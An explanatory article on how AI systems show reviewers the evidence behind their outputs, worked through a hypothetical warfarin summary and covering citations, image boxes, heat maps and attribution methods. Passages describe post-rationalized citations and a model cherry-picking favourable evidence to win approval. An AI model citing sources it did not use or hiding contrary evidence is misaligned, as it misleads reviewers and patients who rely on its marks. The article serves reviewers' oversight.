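# How AI systems show human reviewers the evidence behind their outputs

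## What it means for an AI system to show its evidence

Many AI systems point to evidence for their answers. A chatbot puts a numbered citation after a sentence. Software that examines chest X-rays draws a box around a shadow on the lung. An agent, meaning a language model that works through a task by running programs, may link its final report to a line in a log. These are all evidence marks, which are visible signs that point a human reviewer to part of the input as grounds for an output. The reviewer must decide whether to accept, correct or reject the output, and usually has no time to redo the work.

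In a hypothetical case, a language model summarises a patient's 40-page hospital record and writes "warfarin was stopped on 3 March". Warfarin is a blood thinner, so a surgeon needs to know whether the patient is taking it. The model marks as evidence the entry of 3 March, in which a doctor stops the drug. The surgeon clicks through to the entry and sees that it matches the sentence. But in an entry of 9 March, which the model neither marks nor mentions in the summary, a second doctor restarts the warfarin.

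Although the sentence is true and the mark points to the right line, the surgeon may still operate on a patient who bleeds far more than anyone expected. Finding the fault requires separating three questions that a mark tends to confuse: whether the marked entry supports the sentence, whether the model used that entry, and whether anything relevant was omitted.

### Support, use and omission

A passage supports an output if a person who reads the passage would find the output true or more likely to be true. The entry of 3 March clearly meets this test, and a reader can see that without knowing anything about the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, treats support as a relation between two texts, which holds even if no system ever retrieved the passage. It also requires someone to decide in advance how much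 more likely the passage must make the output. Otherwise, two careful readers will disagree about borderline passages and have no way to settle it.

A system used a passage if removing or altering that passage would have changed the output. Reading the entry will not reveal this. Finding out requires an intervention, most simply ablation, which means deleting or masking part of the input and running the system again. Wang and colleagues point out that more detailed logging does not help much, because a log can show that the software gave the model all forty pages but not which of them affected the output.

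An omission is input that is relevant to the output but unmarked, such as the entry of 9 March. To find one, the reviewer has to read the unmarked part of the record, which the marks were meant to make unnecessary.

The answers can come apart in every direction. Suppose page 38 holds a discharge letter that also gives the date of the stop. The model takes the date from the letter and then attaches its mark to the 3 March entry, because the wording is a close match. Delete the entry and the sentence comes out the same. The marked entry supports the sentence, and the model did not use it. (Deleting only the letter might change nothing either, since the entry could then take its place. This is an awkward feature of any test by removal, and a reason to count alteration as well: change the letter's date to 4 March and the summary's date changes too.)

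The entry of 3 March could instead be a medication list headed "changes today", with warfarin under "continue", and the model could misread it as an instruction to stop the drug. Without the list, the model would not write the sentence, so it used the entry even though the entry contradicts the sentence. A mark on the list would be faithful, meaning that it sits on input the system used, whether or not that input supports the output. It would also be very helpful, because the surgeon would see the mistake within seconds.

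A cited entry might neither support the sentence nor have influenced it. For example, the mark might link to a physiotherapist's note of 3 March that mentions warfarin in passing and had no effect on the summary. Both are true if the original entry supports the sentence and the sentence disappears when that entry is removed. In each of the four cases, the record may or may not contain a restart on 9 March, so all eight combinations are possible. A surgeon who clicks the mark learns whether the entry supports the sentence, but nothing firm about whether it influenced the summary or whether the record contains a restart.

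An entry that the model left unmarked may still have influenced its output. The sentence "Warfarin was stopped on 3 March" is oddly careful, because it stays true whatever happened later. Without the 9 March entry, the model might have written "the patient has been off warfarin since 3 March". If so, the 9 March entry shaped the wording, but no mark leads the surgeon to it.

The later entry also does not contradict the earlier one, since each is true of its own date. Wang and colleagues have a separate relation, "invalidate", for cases where newer and sufficiently authoritative evidence means that nobody may rely on an earlier conclusion any longer, although the record of it remains. The 9 March entry invalidates the surgeon's conclusion that the patient is off the drug. That conclusion was not in the summary, but the summary made it easy to reach. *Time to REFLECT*, a 2026 paper on research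 agents, has a similar worked example of evidence omission, in which someone deletes the strongest findings from an agent's notes on ageing mice. What remains still reads plausibly because it includes a caveat about a gap in the evidence.

Other papers draw some of the same distinctions, but their terms conflict. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it backs the output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce it, though the second term mostly refers to training data, not to a document given to the model. The paper argues that neither kind can replace the other, because a source that confirms a fact does little to explain why the model produced it, and an influential source can be irrelevant to the output's subject. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*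 (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source both supports the output and causally influenced it. By that definition, the mark on the misread medication list is unfaithful. That case is easier to describe under the looser usage, where faithfulness concerns only whether the model used the source.

Wallat and colleagues also named the failure that worries people most here, post-rationalization. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory, then look for a retrieved document that agrees and cite it. The citation is identical to the one it would have produced if it had taken the answer from the document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a citation marker as "a promise about provenance", which is how most readers take it. Whether the promise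 holds depends on whether the model used the document to produce the answer, but readers can check only whether the document supports the answer.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argued that for a single isolated decision, whether an explanation lets a person verify the answer matters more than whether it is faithful to the system's reasoning. For example, a highlighted line in a trusted biography lets a reader verify where Einstein was born, however the system found it. Highlighted phrases in a film review are not enough to verify that the review is favourable, because the rest of the review might outweigh them. Whether the system used the evidence it shows matters more to someone who must judge how it will behave on the next thousand records, and Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help there.

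For the surgeon, that argument addresses the problem of use much better than the problem of omission. Fok gives the example of a maze. One drawn path proves that a way out exists, but a path to one of three exits proves very little about which is nearest. Fok conjectures that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. "Did a doctor stop the warfarin on 3 March?" is like the first maze question, because a single entry can prove it. To answer "Is this patient on warfarin?", the surgeon needs every entry about the drug, or at least the latest. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle and Brown, 2026), an interface for questions about scientific papers, shows information in the sources that the answer left out, as well as supported and unsupported claims.

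### What a mark points to

Every mark depends on a locator, the data that tie it to its place, such as a character range, a page with coordinates, a table cell or a message number. Precision matters because a mark that only opens page 17 of the record leaves the surgeon to search the whole page. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents, grades its locators, which it calls anchors, by what they can prove. An exact match to the text can count as evidence of what an agent did, while an anchor that identifies only a line, a conversational turn or a document just shows where to look.

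An AI system also has to point to the right passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns medical claims backed by word-for-word quotations, separately tracks claims whose quotations are insufficient even though the missing evidence is elsewhere in the text the model read. A reviewer who rejects such a claim because of its quotation makes a reasonable mistake, since the quotation leaves out evidence that the source contains.

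Marks can point to tool outputs as well as pages. A tool output is the text, data or image that a program returns to the model that called it, such as the rows the summariser would have received if it had queried the hospital's pharmacy database. Wang and colleagues insist on distinguishing the call, which is an event, from the output, which has content that can support or contradict a claim. The surgeon would learn nothing about warfarin from a mark that shows only that the model queried the database.

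### What chooses the marks

Something has to decide which parts of the input get a mark. That something is the selector, and it comes in five kinds.

| Selector | Access to the answering model's computation | Possible stake in the reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A formula that computes attribution scores (estimates of how much each part of the input influenced the output) | Direct: it works from the model's internal values, or from changes in the output when the input changes | None of its own, but the people who deploy it choose the formula |
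| A search engine | None: it matches the question or the answer to passages | Usually none, though its operator may have one |
| The answering model | It performed the computation; whether it can report on it is in dispute | Real, if its training rewarded answers that people accept |
| A second model | Usually none: it works from the question, the answer and the documents | Depends on its training and on who runs it |
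| A person | None, without special tools | Anything from none (an outside annotator) to strong (the vendor) |

A search engine that runs before the model answers limits what the model can use, but one that runs afterwards produces marks that cannot reflect how the answer came about. Wallat and colleagues call such marks unfaithful by design. A second model that looks for supporting passages has much the same limitation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives such a model a question, a statement and a set of numbered documents, and asks it to copy supporting passages word for word. This is a sensible way to find support, but it does not show whether the first model used those passages. For the warfarin sentence, it could easily return only the entry of 3 March.

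It is unclear whether the model that wrote an answer has special knowledge of where the answer came from. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one test of this, which is whether a model predicts facts about its own outputs better than a different model with the same information. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence for such privileged access is mixed. A model could also report its sources correctly without introspection, just as a colleague might guess them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), on training models to report what influenced them, claims only "accurate self-attribution, not introspection". Wang and colleagues class a citation that a model generates for itself as a declaration, their weakest grade of record.

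*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. For example, a company and the doctors who use its skin-cancer software both want correct diagnoses, but a bank that has refused a loan does not want to give the applicant grounds for a lawsuit. Since different formulas can give different explanations of the same decision, the bank can pick whichever suits it, and the applicant would struggle to notice. The formula's lack of any stake is therefore less reassuring than it looks in the table, because the people who choose the formula may have one.

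This can happen without anyone intending it. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) separates descriptive explanations, which track the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. If developers score explanations by how well users like them, explanations that match what users already believed will at some point score higher. The same pressure plausibly applies to an answering model whose training rewards approval. Such a model can cherry-pick without fabricating anything, by marking only the true passages that favour its output. The warfarin marks are consistent with either cherry-picking or an innocent oversight, and the surgeon can't tell which from the screen.

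### Two views of what marks do

On one view, marks make checking easy enough that people do it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that reviewers weigh the effort of checking against the ease of simply agreeing, so reducing that effort makes checking more attractive. The surgeon might need ten minutes to find the 3 March entry unaided, but needs only a few seconds with the mark.

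On the other view, marks persuade people who never check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, and on the principle of social proof, that people take endorsement by others as a sign of quality. A citation looks like an endorsement by a source, and the possibility of checking it reassures readers whether or not they click.

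Under both views, reviewers will accept more correct outputs when those outputs carry marks. The views differ on overreliance, which is a reviewer's acceptance of AI outputs that are wrong. Marks should reduce overreliance if the first view is right, and leave it unchanged or increase it if the second is. A survey in which people report more trust in answers with citations cannot show which view is right, because under either one, citations would increase trust in a system that is mostly correct.

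Fok objects to judging reliance by outcomes at all. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and the human 60%, deferring to the AI is good policy, and it seems perverse to call the deference inappropriate on the one occasion when the AI errs. That objection is fair when judging the person. But the count of accepted errors is the right measure for deciding whether to add marks to a hospital system, because that decision requires knowing how many errors get past reviewers with and without the marks.

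The surgeon's case does not fit either view well. She checked because the mark made checking easy, and she found no error. But if she reads the summary as an account of what the patient is taking today, she has still accepted a wrong output.

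## Visual marks for text, images, tables and screens

The mark on the 3 March entry could be a yellow highlight in the record, a bracketed number after the sentence, or a copy of the entry beside the summary. Marks differ in whether they show which item is the evidence (identity), where that item begins and ends (extent), and how much it influenced the output (strength). Most show only one or two of these, and the surgeon has to guess the rest.

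### Text

| Mark | What it conveys | What it leaves out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Identity and extent, plus strength if the shade varies | Which part of the answer the passage belongs to | Unmarked text looks unimportant |
| Underline | Identity and extent | Strength | Looks like a link or a spelling error |
| Bracketed number | Identity of the source | Extent, in both the answer and the source | One number after two claims seems to cover both |
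| Copied quotation | The exact words | The text around them | A cut can change the meaning |
| Hover card (a small panel that opens under the pointer) | Identity, often with a short extract | Anything for a reader who never hovers | The extract may be the start of the document, not the relevant passage |
| List of sources | Which documents the system cites | Which claim each one supports | A long list looks like strong evidence |
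| Side panel aligned with the answer | Which passage goes with which sentence | The rest of the source | A blank space may mean no evidence, or a failed match |

Quotations are quick to check, but they can easily leave out important words. If the 3 March entry reads "Stop warfarin until after the biopsy, then restart," the quotation "Stop warfarin" matches the record word for word. Software that compares the two detects no error, but the surgeon doesn't see the instruction to restart. Highlighting the same two words in the original keeps the full sentence visible, but she has to open the record to read it.

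Bracketed numbers take up little room, but they do not show how much of the answer they cover. If a single number follows a sentence in a summary stating that a doctor stopped the warfarin and that the patient has no history of bleeding, the source may support both claims or only the second. A number after each claim removes this ambiguity.

Shading can convey strength, but readers may not know what the colour means. The surgeon might take a dark yellow entry to be the one that influenced the summary most, the one the model is most confident about, or just one that belongs to the category "medication". A one-line legend would tell them which is meant. Researchers have compared some of these layouts in experiments with readers, but the faults described here follow from the designs.

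### Images

A box needs only four numbers, so it takes little space to store and is easy to draw, but it includes background unless the object is an upright rectangle. Even the tightest box around a circular nodule is 21% background. A box around a thin catheter that crosses the chest diagonally is nearly all background, so a reviewer can't tell whether the software found the catheter or something beside it. An outline avoids this problem by following the object's edge, but it can suggest too much precision. The edge of a pneumonia on an X-ray is often blurred, and two radiologists would draw it differently.

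An arrow or a point shows the location of a finding but not its extent. An arrow that ends in the lower left lung could refer to a 5 mm nodule or to the whole lobe. A circle shows roughly where to look, less precisely than a box, and a reader may mistake the ring for a boundary. An enlarged crop makes detail visible but removes position and scale, so a 4 mm nodule and a 4 cm mass can fill the same panel. A scale bar and a small copy of the full image would restore both.

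Another option is to dim or blur everything except the evidence. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) gives two reasons to prefer blurring to a transparent layer of colour: the layer's colours can interfere with those of the image, and the unimportant regions stay visible and attract attention. But a reviewer looking for omissions needs to see those regions. For example, blurring the right lung in a chest image makes it harder to notice something the software missed there.

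Any mark on an image can cover what it points to, so reviewers need a way to switch marks off. Smaller marks also help. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked online workers to count sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs, with about 36 people in each of seven conditions. Without marks, the average count was off by 3.7. Correct boxes reduced the error to 1.5, and a dot at the centre of each animal reduced it to 0.7. Neighbouring boxes overlap, and the overlaps form extra rectangles that a hurried person may count. People only need to tell the animals apart to count them, so showing each animal's extent mostly added clutter. Dots would presumably be much worse than boxes for measuring a tumour, because they don't show its extent.

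### Which boxes people prefer

Engineers usually judge a box by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. Identical boxes score 1. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left scores 0.5, and so does a centred box with twice or half the correct area. People who look at the box don't treat these errors as equal, though they may be equally bad if the box only feeds another program.

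Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022), in *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, asked more than 70 people to compare pairs of boxes with the same IoU (intersection over union) score, one too small and one too large. At scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, participants preferred the larger box regardless of object size. At 0.9, the two boxes looked so similar that the preference largely disappeared. The boxes were artificial, and the participants came from research groups and the researchers' own circles.

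A larger study used object detectors, which are programs that find and label objects in images. In *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*, Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024) recruited 123 people and took boxes from three widely used detectors on 90 everyday photographs. Participants saw each box at 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its original area and chose the version or versions that best identified a named object. They chose enlarged boxes more often than original or shrunken ones, for all three detectors and for objects of all sizes, but showed no clear overall preference between 1.5 and 2 times the original area.

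The boxes people liked score very poorly on average precision, the usual benchmark metric, which counts a box as correct only if its overlap score passes a threshold. For the detector Faster R-CNN, average precision fell from 36.7% to 5.5% when the boxes grew by half, and to zero when they doubled in area. Much of the drop is simple arithmetic, since doubling the area of even a perfect box lowers its overlap score to 0.5, the lowest threshold in the benchmark.

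In a follow-up, Strafforello and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN with a larger penalty for boxes that are too small than for boxes that are too large. They then asked online workers to pick the best of four boxes and collected 660 judgements. The workers most often chose boxes from a retrained version that averaged about 1.2 times the correct size (37.1%). The original boxes got 27.4%, and a more strongly retrained version got 21.2%. Boxes enlarged by a fixed factor of 1.5, which had done well in the main study, came last with 14.2%. The three larger options may have split the vote, but for large objects almost nobody chose the fixed enlargement (1.9%). People seem to prefer a small margin, especially around small objects, to the biggest box.

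Individual photographs suggest why. A tight box could cut off the candle on a birthday cake, or its outline could cover a cat's ears and tail. Participants preferred a tight box when a larger one would have included part of a second chair. But the pictures were easy, and participants didn't have to decide whether the detector was right. On an X-ray, the extra margin might contain tissue that a doctor mistakes for the finding, and only reader studies can show how boxes affect radiologists' accuracy.

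How closely boxes fit objects may matter less than whether the right objects have boxes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites earlier work that found it hard to train people to tell an overlap of 0.3 from one of 0.7. In the aquarium study, de Witte and colleagues shifted boxes to an overlap of 0.5. The counting error, at 1.3, and trust in the system hardly changed, though workers took 29.7 seconds per image instead of 17.0. Removing half the boxes raised the error to 2.2, and adding an equal number of false ones raised it to 2.5. Both changes lowered trust from about 64 out of 100 to below 30.

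### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by its attribution score, so it can show how strong the attribution is as well as where it is. But software usually rescales the scores first, so the colours show only relative strength.

Suppose a program masks three regions of a chest X-ray in turn and records how far the estimated probability of pneumonia falls. On one X-ray the falls are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, so even the most important region accounts for only four percentage points. On another they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A common formula, min-max rescaling, stretches each set of scores to the range 0 to 1:

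rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

On the first X-ray, the middle region gets (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.33. On the second it gets (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.4 − 0.1), which is also 0.33.

| Region | Weak scores | Strong scores | Either set, rescaled alone | Weak scores on a fixed scale of 0 to 0.5 | Strong scores on the same fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
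| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

After rescaling, the two maps look the same, with a bright red spot on region 3, even though nothing on the first X-ray mattered much. Dividing by the highest score instead has the same problem, because it gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives both formulas and notes that they are vulnerable to outliers. If one stray spot on the first X-ray scored 0.4, region 3 would drop from 1 to 0.1 or less and almost vanish from the map.

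*Visual-TCAV* (2024) measured how much false colour this produces. The researchers added lettered, coloured squares to photographs, trained an image classifier on them, and mapped where the classifier detected each kind of square. On photographs without the square, where the map should be almost blank, rescaling each map separately gave an average value of 0.44 for one kind of square and 0.27 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using limits fixed beforehand from example images gave averages of 0.003 and 0.001. Both methods located the square about equally well on photographs that contained it, so a test on those photographs alone would have missed the problem.

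A fixed scale makes maps comparable, but faint differences become hard to see. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) therefore offers separate scales for seeing detail and a shared scale for comparing magnitudes. It sets the top of each scale at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme values don't wash out the rest. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes its limits from percentiles across a whole set of maps and hides any region that doesn't score highly relative to the set. Because this threshold is relative, the top few percent would still be shown even if nothing mattered in any of the images.

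A legend with a colour bar from 0 to 0.04 lets a doctor see that the red spot represents a small effect, provided she reads the bar and knows that 0.04 is small. The legend should also name the quantity, since red is as ambiguous here as dark yellow is in text, and explain how the map treats evidence against the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) draws its maps in two ways, one that ignores the sign of importance and one that uses different colours for positive and negative. When the sign is ignored, a region that made pneumonia seem less likely can look exactly like one that made it seem more likely.

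How software draws the scores also affects what people accept. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, compared heat maps, contour lines and masks that show only regions above a cutoff. Each of the 90 participants saw one style. In each of 60 trials, they saw nine versions of a map, with different cutoffs or colour ranges, and picked those that captured the object in the photograph. When the map spilled over the object's edges, people accepted an average of 4.2 contour versions and 3.9 heat maps, but only 2.6 masks. They seem to have discounted the fainter regions, and a mask cannot draw a region faintly. Across all styles, they accepted more versions of maps that were too large (3.6) than too small (2.4), as with the preference for roomy boxes.

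All three styles used the same scores, so a developer could make a poor map look better just by drawing it differently. Zhao and colleagues tested only one way of computing heat maps, Grad-CAM, and asked whether the map fitted the object, not whether the classifier was right. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. If the grid has 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers a 32-pixel square of a 224-pixel image, and enlarging and blending the cells produces the smooth blob on the screen.

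### Numbered labels

A numbered label ties words in an answer to a region of an image. If the model writes "the lamp (12)", the reviewer looks for the 12 in the image. This technique, called Set-of-Mark, was first used to help models rather than human reviewers. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V could describe a photograph but was poor at giving accurate coordinates for objects in it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, used separate software to divide an image into regions and print a number on each. GPT-4V could then refer to a region by its number, and other software could look up that region's exact pixels.

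With these labels, GPT-4V beat a specially trained model at finding objects from descriptions. The researchers had to submit each image by hand through ChatGPT, so they used at most 100 images per task.

A label at the centre of a large object could land on a smaller object in front of it, so Yang and colleagues label the smallest region first, exclude the regions already labelled from each larger one, and put each label at the point farthest from the remaining edges. If a label would cover almost the whole region, they move it slightly outside. They also advise against using numbers on a page of arithmetic or letters on a screenshot of a document, since the labels could be confused with the content. Human reviewers might also mistake the numbers for a ranking.

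Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Prompting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, survey this and related techniques, including boxes, arrows, scribbles and red circles that people add to images for models to read. They warn that models can ignore or misinterpret these marks. A label on the input image therefore doesn't prove that the model used the labeled region.

Practice has since split between plain and labelled screenshots. According to *GUI-Actor* (2025), agents that operate computers have moved towards plain screenshots, and models commonly write the position of a click as text. This was still a weak point in late 2025. In *D-GARA* (2025), the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 dropped by almost 35% when it had to work out positions from the screenshot alone, without the coordinates in the app's layout file. *Video2GUI* (2026) asks a model for both a centre point and a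 box. But *GPTNT* (2026), which tests models on a bomb-defusing game, still labels every part that the model can operate. The labels are letters, and one part of the bomb also displays letters, but this caused no noticeable confusion because the two looked different and sat in different places.

The labels in *GPTNT* are unique only within one view, so a log line such as "pressed C" could refer to different buttons at different moments. A reviewer needs the matching screenshot to identify the button.

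### Screens, tables and audio

On a screenshot, a point shows where an agent clicked but not what it was trying to click. *GUI-Libra* (2026) uses tests that count a click as correct if it falls anywhere inside the target's box. That is reasonable for scoring, but a reviewer who sees only the point may not know whether the target was a button or the panel around it, so an outline of the target is more informative. The reviewer also needs the next screenshot to see whether the click worked.

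*Beyond Binary* (2026) has a model evaluate possible clicks, each marked with a red circle 50 pixels across. Each click gets its own copy of the screenshot, because several marks on one image are easy to mix up. Marking clicks this way would probably help human reviewers too, though a circle that size can enclose several icons on a crowded toolbar.

Marking evidence with coordinates can introduce other errors. *Video2GUI* uses a scale from 0 to 1000 for every screen size and puts the vertical value first. Software that expects the horizontal value first would draw the box in the wrong place, and the reviewer would blame the model. The scale is also coarse on large screens, with one step covering about 5 pixels on a screenshot 5,120 pixels wide.

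In a table, a marked cell gives identity and extent exactly, but the mark should also include the row and column headings. A cell that contains "2.6" is useful to the surgeon only if she can see that the column is INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and that the row is 8 March. An average or a trend depends on many cells, so marking only one suggests much more than that cell can prove. A locator should store a permanent identifier, because one that stores "row 14" will point to a different patient once someone reorders the table.

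For audio, the usual mark is a time span. A start time alone doesn't show the reviewer how long to listen, and a span that begins half a second late can cut off the first word of "don't stop the warfarin". A span also can't separate two people who speak at once. Highlighting a transcript makes checking faster, but the reviewer then depends on the transcript being right.

### Granularity

The system could mark the whole record, a page, a paragraph, a sentence or a phrase as support for the warfarin sentence. If a page has 400 words and the surgeon reads 240 words a minute, the 40-page record takes her more than an hour to read. A page takes 100 seconds, an 80-word paragraph 20 seconds and a 12-word sentence 3 seconds.

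Marking a page instead of the whole record saves the reviewer most of the search time, but she no longer sees what happened on other pages. Marking a paragraph saves her from searching the page, but may leave out a heading that changes the paragraph's meaning, such as "Medication before admission". Marking a sentence lets her compare one claim with one statement, but a sentence such as "Stopped it this morning" is unclear without the previous one, which names the drug. Marking a phrase shows exactly which words matter, such as the date, but a phrase is the easiest to take out of context. For example, a mark on "stop warfarin" can leave out the "do not" before it.

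Smaller marks also need more accurate locators. An error of ten characters makes no difference to a page-level mark but can put a phrase-level mark on the wrong words. Some claims have no specific passage to highlight. "The patient has no history of bleeding" is supported only if the whole record contains no such entry, so the system should show which pages it searched.

A system can combine levels by highlighting the sentence while keeping the paragraph, its heading and its date in view. Even then, a precise mark draws attention away from everything else. If the 9 March entry is further down the same page, a surgeon who goes straight to two highlighted words may miss it, though they would probably find it if they had to read the page.

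## How a system selects the input it marks

Systems commonly select what to mark in one of four ways. A system can compute how much each part of the input influenced the answer, search for passages that match the finished answer, let the model write its own citations, or have the model write placeholders that a program fills from a table. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, and each is prone to a particular kind of error.

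| Method | Extra cost for one answer | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | From a fraction of one run of the model to hundreds of runs | Low scores for evidence that appears twice |
| Search after the answer | One search per sentence, with no extra runs of the answering model | A mark on a passage that agrees with the answer but did not influence it |
| Citations the model writes | A few more words of output | A plausible citation to the wrong passage |
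| Placeholders | Almost nothing, but the data must be in a table | A perfect copy from the wrong cell |

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

An image classifier turns the pixels of an X-ray into a number, such as a score for pneumonia. The gradient of that score at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from output to input, gives the gradient for every pixel. This takes little computation, but maps of raw pixel gradients tend to look like speckle. Grad-CAM avoids the speckle by working on a coarser grid deep inside the network.

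It starts from the network's feature maps, small grids of numbers that each record how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. It averages the gradient of the pneumonia score over each map to get that map's weight, multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero:

heat map = max(0, weight 1 × map 1 + weight 2 × map 2 + …)

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

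Suppose there are only two maps, each with four cells. Map 1 responds to hazy tissue and holds a 4 in the lower left. Map 2 responds to sharp rib edges and holds a 3 in the upper right. All other cells are zero. If map 1 has a weight of 0.5 and map 2 has a weight of −0.2, the lower left gets 2.0 and the upper right gets −0.6, which the method sets to 0. The doctor sees a red spot in the lower left and nothing in the upper right, although the upper right counted against pneumonia. She also can't tell which pattern produced the spot, because the heat map would look the same if map 1 had responded to lettering on the film.

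Another weakness of gradients is that they describe only tiny changes. A classifier might add up the strength of two shadows and cap the total at 1. If each shadow has a strength of 1, making either one slightly fainter changes nothing, so both gradients are zero. Yet removing both shadows would reverse the diagnosis. Gradient scores exist for text too, and Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that such approximations can underestimate the effect of deleting a passage.

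### Removing one passage at a time

With text, a system can just delete the passage and see what happens. The model doesn't have to write a new answer each time. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so software can feed it the original answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability of the whole. The attribution score of passage *i* is then:

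score of passage *i* = log p(answer given all passages) − log p(answer given all passages but *i*)

The leave-one-out score is the drop in the log probability of the answer when a passage is removed from the input. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) calls it perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance. With natural logarithms, a score of 0 means that removing the passage doesn't change the probability of the answer, and a score of 0.69 means that removing it halves that probability.

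Suppose a model reads three passages, is asked when the warfarin was stopped, and answers "3 March". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Passage removed | Probability of "3 March" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| Entry of 3 March, which stops the warfarin | 0.02 | log(0.80 / 0.02) = 3.69 |
| Blood results of 2 March | 0.78 | log(0.80 / 0.78) = 0.03 |
| Physiotherapist's note that mentions warfarin | 0.85 | log(0.80 / 0.85) = −0.06 |

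The entry of 3 March is decisive, since the answer becomes 40 times less likely without it. The physiotherapist's note has a negative score because the answer becomes slightly more likely without it.

This method requires one run of the model for each passage, plus one for the full input. The 40-page record has about 16,000 words, so scoring 80-word paragraphs takes 201 runs, and scoring 12-word sentences takes more than 1,300. Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. If a note reads "Aspirin continued. Warfarin reviewed. Stopped it this morning," then removing the middle sentence makes it sound as if the doctor stopped the aspirin. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which deleting a sentence about one man makes "he" refer to another.

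### When the record states a fact twice

The discharge letter on page 38 also gives the date of the stop. Adding it as a fourth passage makes the answer slightly more likely but makes the scores much less useful.

| Passage removed | Probability of "3 March" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | |
| Entry of 3 March | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Discharge letter | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.02 | 3.71 |

The record states the date twice, so when the software removes either copy, the model can still read the other. Both copies therefore score close to zero, about the same as the blood results, and a system that marks only high-scoring passages would mark nothing. The surgeon could reasonably conclude that the model made up the date.

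Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, treat low scores for repeated text as an advantage, because repetition can create a false impression that many sources agree. In their example, someone asks the way to a café, two people say to turn left, and a third gives different directions. They want the explanation to credit the first person and give the second almost no credit. But their formula scores each item by what it adds to all the others, and they prove that two exact duplicates both get zero, so if the second person had used the first person's exact words, neither would get credit for the left turn.

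Duplicate facts are common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions from a benchmark of long PDFs and found that 19.5% of those in their test sample relied on a fact that also appeared outside the officially correct passage. Financial reports restate the same figures in several places, and 14 of the 26 questions about them relied on a duplicated fact. An AI model labelled the duplicates, but two human reviewers checked a sample and found that it had missed copies more often than it had invented them.

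They then covered the official passage and asked four models the questions again, while a copy remained elsewhere in the six pages of input. Between 76% and 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, but only 20% to 53% did when the researchers covered every copy they had labelled. So for roughly half of the answers (41% to 56%, depending on the model), removing one passage would have wrongly suggested that the answer did not depend on the fact. These were small, selected sets of 25 to 32 correct answers per model, so the percentages could be quite different for other documents.

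One remedy is to remove all the copies together, but the software has to find them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in a passage, searched the document for the same figures and phrases, and had the model check each match. This found 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it picked did contain one. Masking the passages it found still recovered 78% of the difference in effect between masking one passage and masking every labelled copy. Even a perfect version of this method wouldn't show the surgeon whether the model had read the date in the entry or in the letter, since the answer is lost only when both are removed.

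Another remedy is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit. Calculating it involves adding the passages one at a time, recording how much each addition raises the log probability, and averaging over every possible order. With the other two passages always present, only the order of the entry and the letter matters. The entry raises the log probability by log(0.81 / 0.02) = 3.70 if it comes first and by only 0.02 if it comes second, for an average of 1.86. The letter gets 1.85 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the full 3.71. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this rule always gives equal values to documents that contribute equally.

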